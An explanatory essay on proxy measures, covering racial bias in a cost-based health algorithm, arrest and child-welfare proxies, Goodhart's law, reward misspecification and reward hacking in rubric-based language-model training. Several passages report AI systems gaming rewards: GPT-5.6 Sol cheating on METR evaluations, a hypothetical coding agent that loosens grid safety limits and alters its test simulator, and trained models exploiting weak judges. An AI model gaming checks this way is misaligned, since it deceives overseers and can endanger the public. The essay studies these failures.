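Outside researchers can seldom examine a company's algorithm closely, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, inputs, label and patients' medical records. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared how sick Black and White patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

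A count of diagnosed conditions is also a proxy and may have its own bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that substandard care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis. If doctors had missed more illness among Black patients, the real gap would be larger than one condition. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

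To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated swapping a White patient just above the cutoff with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no algorithm can know in advance, and it only moved Black patients in and White patients out. The 46.5% therefore shows how large the gap was, but a better algorithm would not necessarily reach it.

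### Predicting the wrong variable perfectly

The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A developer who checked whether the scores matched later costs would have found almost no racial bias.

The bias arose because the link between need and cost differed by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, even with insurance, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. In one randomised trial, Black patients took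 up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that need runs from 1 to 10 and that groups A and B each have 100 people at every level. Each unit of need leads to $100 of spending in group A but only $70 in group B. An algorithm predicts everyone's spending exactly, and a programme admits people whose predicted spending is at least $700.

| Need | Spending in group A | Admitted? | Spending in group B | Admitted? |
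|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $600 | No | $420 | No |
| 7 | $700 | Yes | $490 | No |
| 8 | $800 | Yes | $560 | No |
| 9 | $900 | Yes | $630 | No |
| 10 | $1,000 | Yes | $700 | Yes |

The programme admits people in group A whose need is 7 or more, but people in group B only if their need is 10. Group A gets 400 places and group B gets 100, although the two groups have identical needs. If the same 500 places went to the people with the greatest need, each group would get 250.

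More data or a better algorithm could not improve these predictions, because they contain no errors. Hiding people's group from the algorithm would not help either, because it would still predict spending. If the programme's managers knew that a unit of need costs $70 in group B, they could convert spending back into need. But to learn that, they would have to measure need in some other way.

The harm comes from the difference in average cost per unit of need between the groups, not just from cost being an imperfect measure of need. If a unit of need instead cost $100 on average in both groups, with the same random variation, the programme would still turn away some people it should have admitted, but it would admit about as many from one group as from the other.

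### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three algorithms of their own, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3% of a group whose records were not used in training.

| Label | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's chronic conditions | Black patients |
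|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm was best at finding patients with high values of its own label, but the others did nearly as well. The Black share of the highest-risk group, however, almost doubled between the first label and the last, a difference that a team looking only at accuracy might have missed. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, found a similar pattern when they applied a new statistical measure to health claims data. High-risk Black and White patients differed significantly when total cost defined the risk, but not when chronic conditions did.

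The algorithm's manufacturer repeated Obermeyer and colleagues' analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. At the same risk scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

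An index that still includes cost may well keep some of cost's bias. In the invented example, suppose the programme averages each person's need with their spending divided by 100. A person in group A with a need of 7 still scores 7. In group B, each unit of need now adds 0.85 to the score instead of 0.7, so the programme admits people with a need of 9 as well as 10, but still turns away those with a need of 7 or 8.

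Future cost was a defensible label, since one aim of these programmes is to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that the programmes save money mostly by preventing sudden deteriorations that lead to very expensive care, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget might therefore do better to predict avoidable costs. Using any of the three labels also assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which depends on counterfactual outcomes that nobody observes.

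### Rearrest and contact with child welfare services

A proxy can also depart from its target in other ways. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes five, each corresponding to a part of a causal diagram. In the diagram, people make a decision using recorded and unrecorded information. That decision may affect both the target, which nobody observes directly, and the proxy, which appears in the data.

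The table applies them to two common proxies. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but developers train programs to predict rearrest. Child welfare agencies want to know whether a child is in danger of abuse or neglect, but developers train programs to predict later contact with services, such as another report about the family or a placement in foster care.

| Problem | Rearrest as a proxy for crime | Contact with services as a proxy for neglect |
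|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error: the record differs systematically from the target | Police miss many crimes and arrest some innocent people | Agencies hear only about families that somebody reports |
| Intervention effects: past decisions changed the outcome | Drug treatment ordered by a judge may have prevented a crime | An investigation may have led to help that ended the neglect |
| Selective labels: the outcome appears only after one of the possible decisions | Courts see new arrests only among defendants they released | Some outcomes, such as foster care, appear only for families that staff investigated |
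| Selection bias: past decisions left some people over- or under-represented | The data include few released defendants from groups that judges usually jailed | Families that staff investigated more readily take up more of the data |
| Confounding: something unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome | A judge may have noticed signs of addiction that nobody wrote down | A caller may have described a danger that never entered the database |

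When a decision has no effect on the outcome, measurement error is the only one of the five problems that can arise. For example, guessing how many jelly beans are in a jar doesn't change the number. Courts and child welfare agencies can face all five problems at once, and Guerdan and colleagues found that few existing technical remedies deal with several together.

Measurement error does the most damage when it varies with who people are or where they live. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 released defendants, of whom 300 commit another crime. Police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in one district and 30% in the other. The rearrest rates are then 18% and 9%, so a program that predicts rearrest perfectly will rate defendants in the more heavily policed district as twice as risky on average. If police arrested 45% of reoffenders in both districts, both rearrest rates would be 13.5%, which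 would still understate reoffending, but by the same amount in each district.

Guerdan and colleagues cite the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, whose developers wanted to estimate the risk of maltreatment before the county intervened. Agencies may record new referrals, confirmed allegations, acceptance for services, foster care placements and hospital visits. Most of these depend partly on whether somebody decides to report a family or act on a report. A neglected child who sees a school nurse every week is more likely to have a record than an equally neglected child who sees nobody outside the family.

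In work on child welfare screening, Chouldechova and colleagues proposed a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which helps expose such problems. People imagine a program that predicts the proxy perfectly, then list the worries that would remain. If a county could perfectly predict foster care placements, hotline staff would know which children the county was going to remove from their homes. But this knowledge would partly be about the county's own future decisions, and staff still would not know which neglected children it was going to overlook.

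Liu and colleagues class crime as fundamentally unobservable, so a court cannot get a complete record of it, whereas a hospital can pay for better assessments of its patients' needs. Researchers can still learn about some offences without using arrests. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite a study that used mobile phone movements to estimate how often people were speeding. The researchers found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods, even after accounting for the amount of speeding.

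### When extra information makes decisions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when the label is a biased proxy, information that improves predictions of the proxy can make predictions of the target worse. This can happen when developers give an algorithm all the information they have, as they often do, reasoning that helpful information improves predictions and the algorithm can ignore the rest.

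Suppose Adam and Carl were each arrested three times last year. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in Adam's neighbourhood but only a fifth in Carl's, so Adam probably committed about 6 offences and Carl about 15. Suppose also that people like them average 8 offences a year in both neighbourhoods, and that each man's offending tends to move halfway back towards that average.

| | Offences last year | Expected offences next year | Share leading to arrest | Expected arrests next year |
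|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 6 | 7 | 50% | 3.5 |
| Carl | 15 | 11.5 | 20% | 2.3 |

A program that uses only past arrests gives Adam and Carl the same score. If developers add the neighbourhood, the program correctly predicts that Adam will have more arrests. But a judge who treats the score as a measure of the risk of crime will think Adam is more dangerous than Carl, when the opposite is true. Leaving out the neighbourhood would have been better, though the scores still wouldn't have shown that Carl is more dangerous.

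Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a condition under which leaving a feature out of a model will generally improve predictions of the target. The condition is that, among people who are alike on all the other features, this feature is correlated positively with the proxy and negatively with the target, or the other way round. In the example, among people with the same number of past arrests, those in heavily policed neighbourhoods will have more future arrests but commit fewer offences.

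A little algebra shows why. Let *Y*\* be the target, let *p* be the model's prediction without the new feature, and let *p* + *d* be its prediction with the feature, so *d* is the change that the feature makes. Assume there are enough data for both predictions to match the true averages of the proxy. Among people who are alike on the other features, *d* then averages zero. Writing E for the average over everyone, the change in the mean squared error for the target is:

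E[(*p* + *d* − *Y*\*)²] − E[(*p* − *Y*\*)²] = E[*d*²] − 2E[*dY*\*]

If the label is the target itself, E[*dY*\*] equals E[*d*²], so the right-hand side is −E[*d*²] and the new feature reduces the error. This is the usual argument for including every feature. But if the feature tends to raise predictions for people whose true outcome is lower, E[*dY*\*] is negative and the error increases. The error also increases if E[*dY*\*] is positive but less than half of E[*d*²], which means the feature moves predictions in the right direction but much too far.

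Even with label bias, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that more information generally helps if the proxy differs from the target only by independent random noise. But developers can usually calculate a feature's correlation only with the proxy, not with the target, so it is hard to tell whether including the feature will help. The researchers had this problem with the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. Nobody knew which of them had gone on to commit crimes, so the researchers simulated that outcome under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood gave better results if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, while including it gave better results if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The researchers could not tell from the arrest records which assumption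 was right.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could check health care predictions against a measure of need because Obermeyer and colleagues had released a synthetic approximation of their data. Zanger-Tishler's team trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 predictors, including patients' current health, past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The team then counted how many of the patients with the highest scores had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

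Regardless of how many places the programme had, the smaller model found more of these high-need patients and selected more Black patients. Past costs help predict future costs, but they also reflect past differences in access to care. Both models predicted cost, so the improvement came entirely from leaving information out of the smaller one.

A hospital that has records of chronic conditions would probably do better to predict those conditions directly, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The result is more useful to a team that can't measure its target for everyone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the target for a small sample. The sample may be too small to train a model on, but it could still show which features to leave out.

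### How teams settle on a proxy

A hospital might predict cost partly because doing so is convenient and customary. Insurance claims already record costs carefully. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, judged ten of the most widely used health algorithms by how well they predicted cost. A company that predicted something else would have looked worse on this standard comparison, even if its algorithm found sicker patients. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies have built similar tools.

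Prices, laws and other companies' interests can narrow the options further. Passi and Barocas observed this at the company that sold details of car-loan applicants and ended up predicting whether their credit scores were above 500. Dealers had little reason to share their loan decisions. The company could not legally get exact credit scores from the credit bureaus without the applicants' consent. It never bought more data because its data scientist couldn't tell whether the data would help without buying them first.

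These constraints also changed how the project would have affected applicants. Under the original plan, the company would have matched each person with the dealer most likely to approve a loan, which would have given almost everyone some chance. Under the new plan, people with scores below 500 might never have reached a dealer, even if some dealers had lent to people like them before. Passi and Barocas point out that the original plan was not clearly fairer, because it would have followed dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, while a fixed cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they had previously overlooked. The team did not explicitly discuss either effect.

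Organisations sometimes choose a poor target deliberately, rather than because of the data they have. Passi and Barocas describe how some American universities predict how much of a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. Instead of giving one poor student a $20,000 scholarship that covers full tuition, a university can offer $5,000 each to four wealthier students who might otherwise go elsewhere. Those four students each pay the remaining $15,000 a year, which brings in $240,000 over four years. One critic suggested that the results would have been different if the goal had been the most diverse group of students who could reach a given graduation rate. Better measurement would not settle this disagreement, because the university may already be measuring what it wants.

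Passi and Barocas quote an earlier warning that people quickly make many decisions about what to predict, before they know whether a project will succeed, and rarely revisit them. When one proxy leads to another, as in the car-loan project, a team is therefore most likely to notice a bad substitution by comparing the final label with the original goal, not just with the previous step.

### Whether a flawed proxy beats human judgement

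Defenders of these tools can accept all of this and still ask what the alternative is. If a hospital stops using the algorithm, doctors will have to choose patients themselves, and they also make mistakes and have prejudices. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge a long line of research in which statistical predictions outperformed experts at many tasks.

The hospital study offers some evidence on this point, because doctors and administrators made the final decisions about most patients. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled, about 1.3% of the sample, with those who would have been selected for the same number of places under four simulated rules.

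| Who gets the places | Black patients | Share of everyone's chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The patients who actually enrolled | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Patients picked at random from those with similar cost scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| The sickest patients, by predicted health, from those with similar cost scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| The patients with the highest predicted costs | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| The patients with the worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

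The doctors did little to correct the algorithm's bias. The patients who enrolled had no more chronic conditions than patients picked at random from the same score bands. They were slightly more likely to be Black, but the difference could have been due to chance. Even with its flawed proxy, a rule that enrolled the patients with the highest predicted costs would have reached sicker patients than the actual process did, but slightly fewer of them would have been Black.

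But the table doesn't compare the algorithm with unaided doctors, because the doctors were responding to its scores and referrals. Administrative criteria, such as which clinic a patient used and whether she lived in a nursing home, also affected who could join. The doctors may also have known things that the data left out, for instance that a very sick patient already had excellent care from her family. Judging their choices by the number of chronic conditions ignores that knowledge.

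Wider evidence that algorithms predict better than people often has a similar weakness. When researchers compare a judge's predictions with a program's, they usually score both against rearrest. Suppose a judge knows that police arrest people more readily in Adam's neighbourhood, so she considers him less of a risk than Carl. She is right about crime, but the researchers will mark her down for failing to predict arrests. The program will do better because it was trained on the same proxy they use to score it.

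Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of predictive models. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the proxy as if it were the target, gave the people and the model the same information, and ignored any effect of decisions on outcomes. These experiments can show how people respond to a model's advice, but they provide little evidence about whether following it improves decisions when the proxy is biased. No experiment had a way to separate justified doubts about a model's target from an unreasonable dislike of algorithms. Managers therefore can't assume that staff who override a model are wrong.

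This doesn't show that judges are better than programs, because arrest records may mislead a judge just as much, and she may have prejudices that no one can inspect. If both are trying to predict crime and only arrests are recorded, it may be impossible to tell which is more accurate. The case for the program would then have to rest on other grounds, such as consistency or cost.

Predicting chronic conditions from the same records would have served the hospital better than either the cost-based algorithm or the doctors. It would have reached more than twice as much illness as the actual enrolment did, and a larger share of the patients would have been Black. A poor label may beat human judgement, but that is a weak reason to keep it when a better one is available. A widely used algorithm repeats the same mistake in every hospital that buys it, but its manufacturer can correct the mistake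 for all of them by changing the label, which is much easier than changing the habits of thousands of doctors.

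## What optimisation does to an imperfect measure

The hospital's algorithm ranked patients by predicted cost, but its scores gave nobody a reason to increase costs. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes a system's behaviour in whatever way raises its reward. This can break the link between a measure and a goal, even if the two were closely correlated in past data.

Suppose the longer replies in a chatbot's records tend to be better because the chatbot wrote more when it had more to explain. If its developer starts to reward length, training will reinforce anything that adds words, and the chatbot can learn to pad its replies more easily than it can learn medicine or law. The developer could not have seen this problem in the records, because they contain hardly any padded replies.

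This is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified four mechanisms behind the law. The table follows the definitions in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and applies them to the developer who rewards length.

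| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy differs from the goal, so high scores partly reflect the difference | The longest reply is better than average, but not as good as its length suggests |
| Extremal | Optimisation leaves the range in which the link held | Replies of 300 words beat replies of 100, but nobody finishes one of 30,000 |
| Causal | Raising the proxy does not raise the goal, although the two were correlated | Knowledge made past replies both longer and better, while padding only makes them longer |
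| Adversarial | Somebody with a different aim games the proxy | The chatbot adds invisible words that the counter includes |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) provides the causal example. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, which left METR with three very different scores for the model, fits the adversarial mechanism.

The regressional kind is usually the mildest. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get better players than one who picks at random, but not the best ones. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated such selection with a proxy whose correlation with the goal was 0.5. Picking the candidate with the highest proxy score gave about half the improvement of picking by the goal itself. Among 100 candidates, the top scorer is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the proxy but only 1.25 on the goal. Searching through more candidates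 still improves results on the goal, but by less than it raises the proxy score.

That result depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores.

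A few large grading errors can determine which reply is selected. Suppose the true quality of replies is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a grader scores them correctly except for one reply in 1,000, to whose score it mistakenly adds a random amount between 100 and 1,000. A developer generates some replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Replies generated | Chance that at least one has a malfunction | Average true quality of the reply kept |
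|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 5.0 |

With 10,000 replies, the developer does no better than someone who picks at random, although the grader is right 99.9% of the time. A test on a hundred replies would probably have found nothing wrong with the grader.

Researchers have seen the same rise and fall in experiments. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* recounts that when they optimised against a fixed reward model (a model trained to score answers), the scores kept rising, but the "gold" reward, which stood for true quality, peaked and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned against extrapolating from those experiments because the models in them were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

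### When the reward leaves something out

A reward can also fail without measurement errors if it covers only some of the things that matter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case mathematically. In the model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. A designer gives a system a reward that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The system then keeps changing the world to raise that reward.

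One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so they reward only revenue and engagement. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly, ending lower than it started. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes they reward.

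A smaller invented example shows why. Two attributes receive amounts *a* and *b* from a budget of 100. The total value is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before. The system earns reward only for *a*. It starts with 30 units in each attribute and first adds the 40 unused units to *a*. After that, it can raise *a* only by taking from *b*. The last column uses natural logarithms instead of square roots.

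| *a* | *b* | √*a* + √*b* | ln *a* + ln *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 10.95 | 6.80 |
| 70 | 30 | 13.84 | 7.65 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.65 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.95 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.10 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | Falls without limit as *b* approaches 0 |

With square roots, optimisation helps until *a* reaches 70, and only the last unit or so taken from *b* leaves people worse off than at the start. They can never lose much, because the value cannot fall below 10 once the system has spent the whole budget. With logarithms, optimisation also helps until *a* reaches 70, but the loss after that has no limit. The logarithmic form would suit an attribute that people cannot do without, such as breathable air. In both cases the reward rises from the first row to the last, so it does not show when optimisation starts to do harm.

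Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the general conditions for such a loss. It assumes that value and the use of resources both change continuously and increase with every attribute, and that the system eventually pushes its reward to the maximum (or raises it without limit). There are then two conditions:

1. For every level of value *u*, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least *u* is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
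2. At least one unrewarded attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, for any level *u*, however low, complete optimisation brings value down to *u* or below if the second condition's floor is low enough. This holds for every reward that leaves out at least one attribute and for every method of optimisation. The first condition is also necessary, because without it at least one incomplete reward does not guarantee such a loss.

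The proof starts from the state with the highest reward among all those worth at least *u*. From there, the system can raise the reward further by shifting a little from an unrewarded attribute to a rewarded one. The new state has a higher reward than any state worth at least *u*, so it must be worth less than *u*. A system that keeps maximising reward will therefore end up in a state worth less than *u*.

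Both conditions can fail in practice. If the value in the small example were simply *a* + *b*, the two attributes would be perfect substitutes, and moving everything to *a* would raise the value from 60 to 100. If the value still used square roots but a law kept *b* from falling below 20, the system would stop at *a* = 80 and *b* = 20, where the value is 13.42, well above the starting point. The theorem also doesn't cover how soon the loss comes. A weak system might remain for years in the states shown in the first two rows of the table.

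### How much a fixed objective would have to contain

A developer might try to cover everything people care about, at least roughly, by learning a reward from a very large number of human judgements. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that this would not be enough for a sufficiently capable AI. They study consequentialist objectives, which score an outcome regardless of how it came about. Training a system to imitate a person's actions does not use such an objective, because it scores the actions themselves.

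Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe as performance below a threshold set between two baselines. In the first, a robot acts with no information about its surroundings or its designer's wishes, as it might if an untrained neural network controlled it. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, an extremely capable robot fully optimises a randomly chosen objective, and might rearrange the world into something people would hardly recognise.

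Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. It is rewarded for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout, which a less competent agent could not have caused in this way. The designer could forbid this trick after thinking of it, but they argue that there are far too many others to list.

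Their first theorem gives the least information that a safe objective must contain about the designer's true preferences:

information ≥ *D*/*p*

For each outcome, there is some probability that a capable agent aiming for it could bring it about, and *p* is the highest of these probabilities. *D* measures, in bits, how far the safety threshold is above the result of optimising a random objective, and it grows as that result gets closer to worthless. An objective has to identify many acceptable outcomes because most will turn out to be unreachable. If any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the designer needs to list roughly a million.

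The size of this requirement depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the random baseline, with an allowance for its spread, is 0.001. *D* is then about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the objective needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A designer who conveyed this by choosing between pairs of outcomes would need at least 4 billion choices, since each conveys at most one bit. That would be very difficult but not unimaginable. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. A requirement that large assumes that acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare, which is a judgement about the world and not part of the proof.

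The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. Human preferences don't work this way, since someone who dislikes a blackout in one town will dislike one in the next. A second theorem lets outcomes within a group share a value but keeps the groups independent of each other. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could stay just as large, because similar outcomes may all be reachable or all be unreachable. They leave more realistic generalisation to future work.

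Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the new result does not need a reward that omits an attribute or a budget that forces trade-offs. A reward can refer to everything and still contain too little information. But the result concerns an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises an objective fixed in advance. Companies usually stop training early and release a model whose parameters no longer change and which is not explicitly maximising anything. The result therefore does not prove that current training methods lead to disaster. Marklund and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish when such models are safe, and whether continually updating the objective would avert catastrophe.

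### Rubrics as rewards

Much weaker optimisation already causes trouble in the training of language models. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward a model for a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. For medical advice or an essay, many now use a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each. Another language model, called the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In the simplest form:

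reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

This is a weighted index, like the one that scored replies for correctness, clarity and brevity, but the model is now trained to score higher on it.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines nine kinds of flaw, based on experts' criticisms of 85 rubrics. Redundant criteria reward the same thing repeatedly, as when an essay earns five points for clear writing, five for clarity of prose and five for being easy to understand. Misaligned criteria reward something the task did not call for, such as academic citations in a haiku. Hackable criteria reward something easy to inflate, such as listing at least ten advantages and ten disadvantages, without checking whether any of them is relevant.

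The weights can be wrong even if every criterion is sensible. In another of their examples, a memo has to recommend whether to keep a freeze in place. The rubric gives five points each for the right filename, a technical figure and clear headings, but only one for the right recommendation, so a memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15 out of 16. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts tended to give more weight to less essential criteria. A language model simulated the five experts who judged which criteria were essential, so real experts might disagree.

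### Higher scores, worse answers

Training can exploit the judge or the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. The researchers trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge, and had three leading models mark the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they counted how often all three leading models rejected credit that the trained model had newly gained on a criterion.

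| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or only touched on the right topic. The strong judge made these kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that judges could also give answers high scores for claiming to be correct. At one stage of training, all eight answers to a prompt got full marks in 41.2% of cases, and in those cases the scores no longer showed which answer was best.

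A better judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model they had trained on medical questions, using the strong judge, with the same model before training. The three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, by about one point on a seven-point scale, but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise.

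The rubrics may explain why. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% concerned avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation, and the researchers did not repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

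*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the cause more directly by training a model on medical rubrics. Training raised the share of rubric points the model earned from 26.6% to 32.1%, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote and training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the reply, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care.

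The researchers traced much of the loss to scoring answers by adding up points. When they edited the untrained model's answers, naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They then grouped the same criteria and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. Training with this scoring recovered about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it.

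Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each: three about urgent action, four about home care and three about follow-up. Answer A meets all three urgent criteria and one in each other group, so it scores 5. Answer B omits the ambulance but meets the other two urgent criteria, three on home care and two on follow-up, so it scores 7. If the criteria are grouped so that a group earns points only when all its criteria are met, A scores 3 and B scores 0. However, an answer that completed the other two groups could still score 7 without mentioning an ambulance, because points from one group can make up for those lost in another.

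The harm varied by domain. Two judge models from different families compared responses without seeing a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the model without rubric training. For creative and other writing, both almost always preferred the trained model, and for science they disagreed. A developer therefore can't judge from a rising rubric score alone whether rubric training has worked.

### Comparing rubrics with human judgement

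Those results rely on language models as judges, even where physicians wrote the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues checked that their three judges agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but all the models could share blind spots. Most of the evidence from people is about using rubrics to grade answers, before any model has been trained to score well on them.

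In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three experienced graders wrote their own rubrics and marked answers before seeing the automatic scores. Their marks had a correlation of 0.54 with the automatic scores, yet they considered 96% of the automatic scores acceptable or mainly acceptable. Such scores may be good enough to rank models roughly, but with a correlation of 0.54, a model could gain many points without improving.

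Who writes the rubric also matters. *RubricBench* (2026) asked two people to choose the better answer in 100 pairs. They were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% of the time with rubrics written by a language model. Guessing would give 50%. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested eleven ways of generating rubrics automatically and found that the resulting rubrics rewarded rule-breaking answers over honest ones in 8% to 26% of cases. On a harder set of attacks, the measured rate ranged from 33% to 76%, depending on how the researchers verified the violations.

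Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts who compared pairs of research reports agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, and agreed more about law than about the arts. A rubric that perfectly matched one expert's judgements would still often differ from another's.

### What the remedies cost

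The square-root example gives a simple way to compare the main remedies. The best split of the budget is 50 units each, which is worth 14.14.

| What the designer does | *a* | *b* | Value | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards *a* without limit | 100 | 0 | 10.00 | A measure of *a* |
| Stops the system at the right time | 70 | 30 | 13.84 | Knowing when to stop |
| Rewards *a* but forbids changes to *b* | 70 | 30 | 13.84 | A way to tell whether *b* has changed |
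| Changes the reward as conditions change | 50 | 50 | 14.14 | Repeated judgements of which attribute matters more |

Developers can limit optimisation by stopping training early or penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even an objective with very little information can improve on the harmless baseline if optimisation is weak enough. They call this Goldilocks' law. The proof shows that a suitable objective and level of optimisation exist, but not how to find them.

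Developers can't tell from the reward when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the reward was highest at or near the end of training, although scores from the three leading models had peaked around the middle. Developers can pay for a stronger judge to monitor training, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) did every 20 steps, but a judge that uses the same rubric won't detect what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, which compares the model's ordinary behaviour with its behaviour when it can see the rubric. This signal peaked within 100 steps of the point where the three models' scores were highest.

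Limits on optimisation also restrict what a system can learn. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger penalty for departing from the original model restored the score physicians gave only once the model had stopped learning. A company that wants an AI to find a new cancer treatment needs it to do things nobody has shown it how to do, and a tight limit might rule those out.

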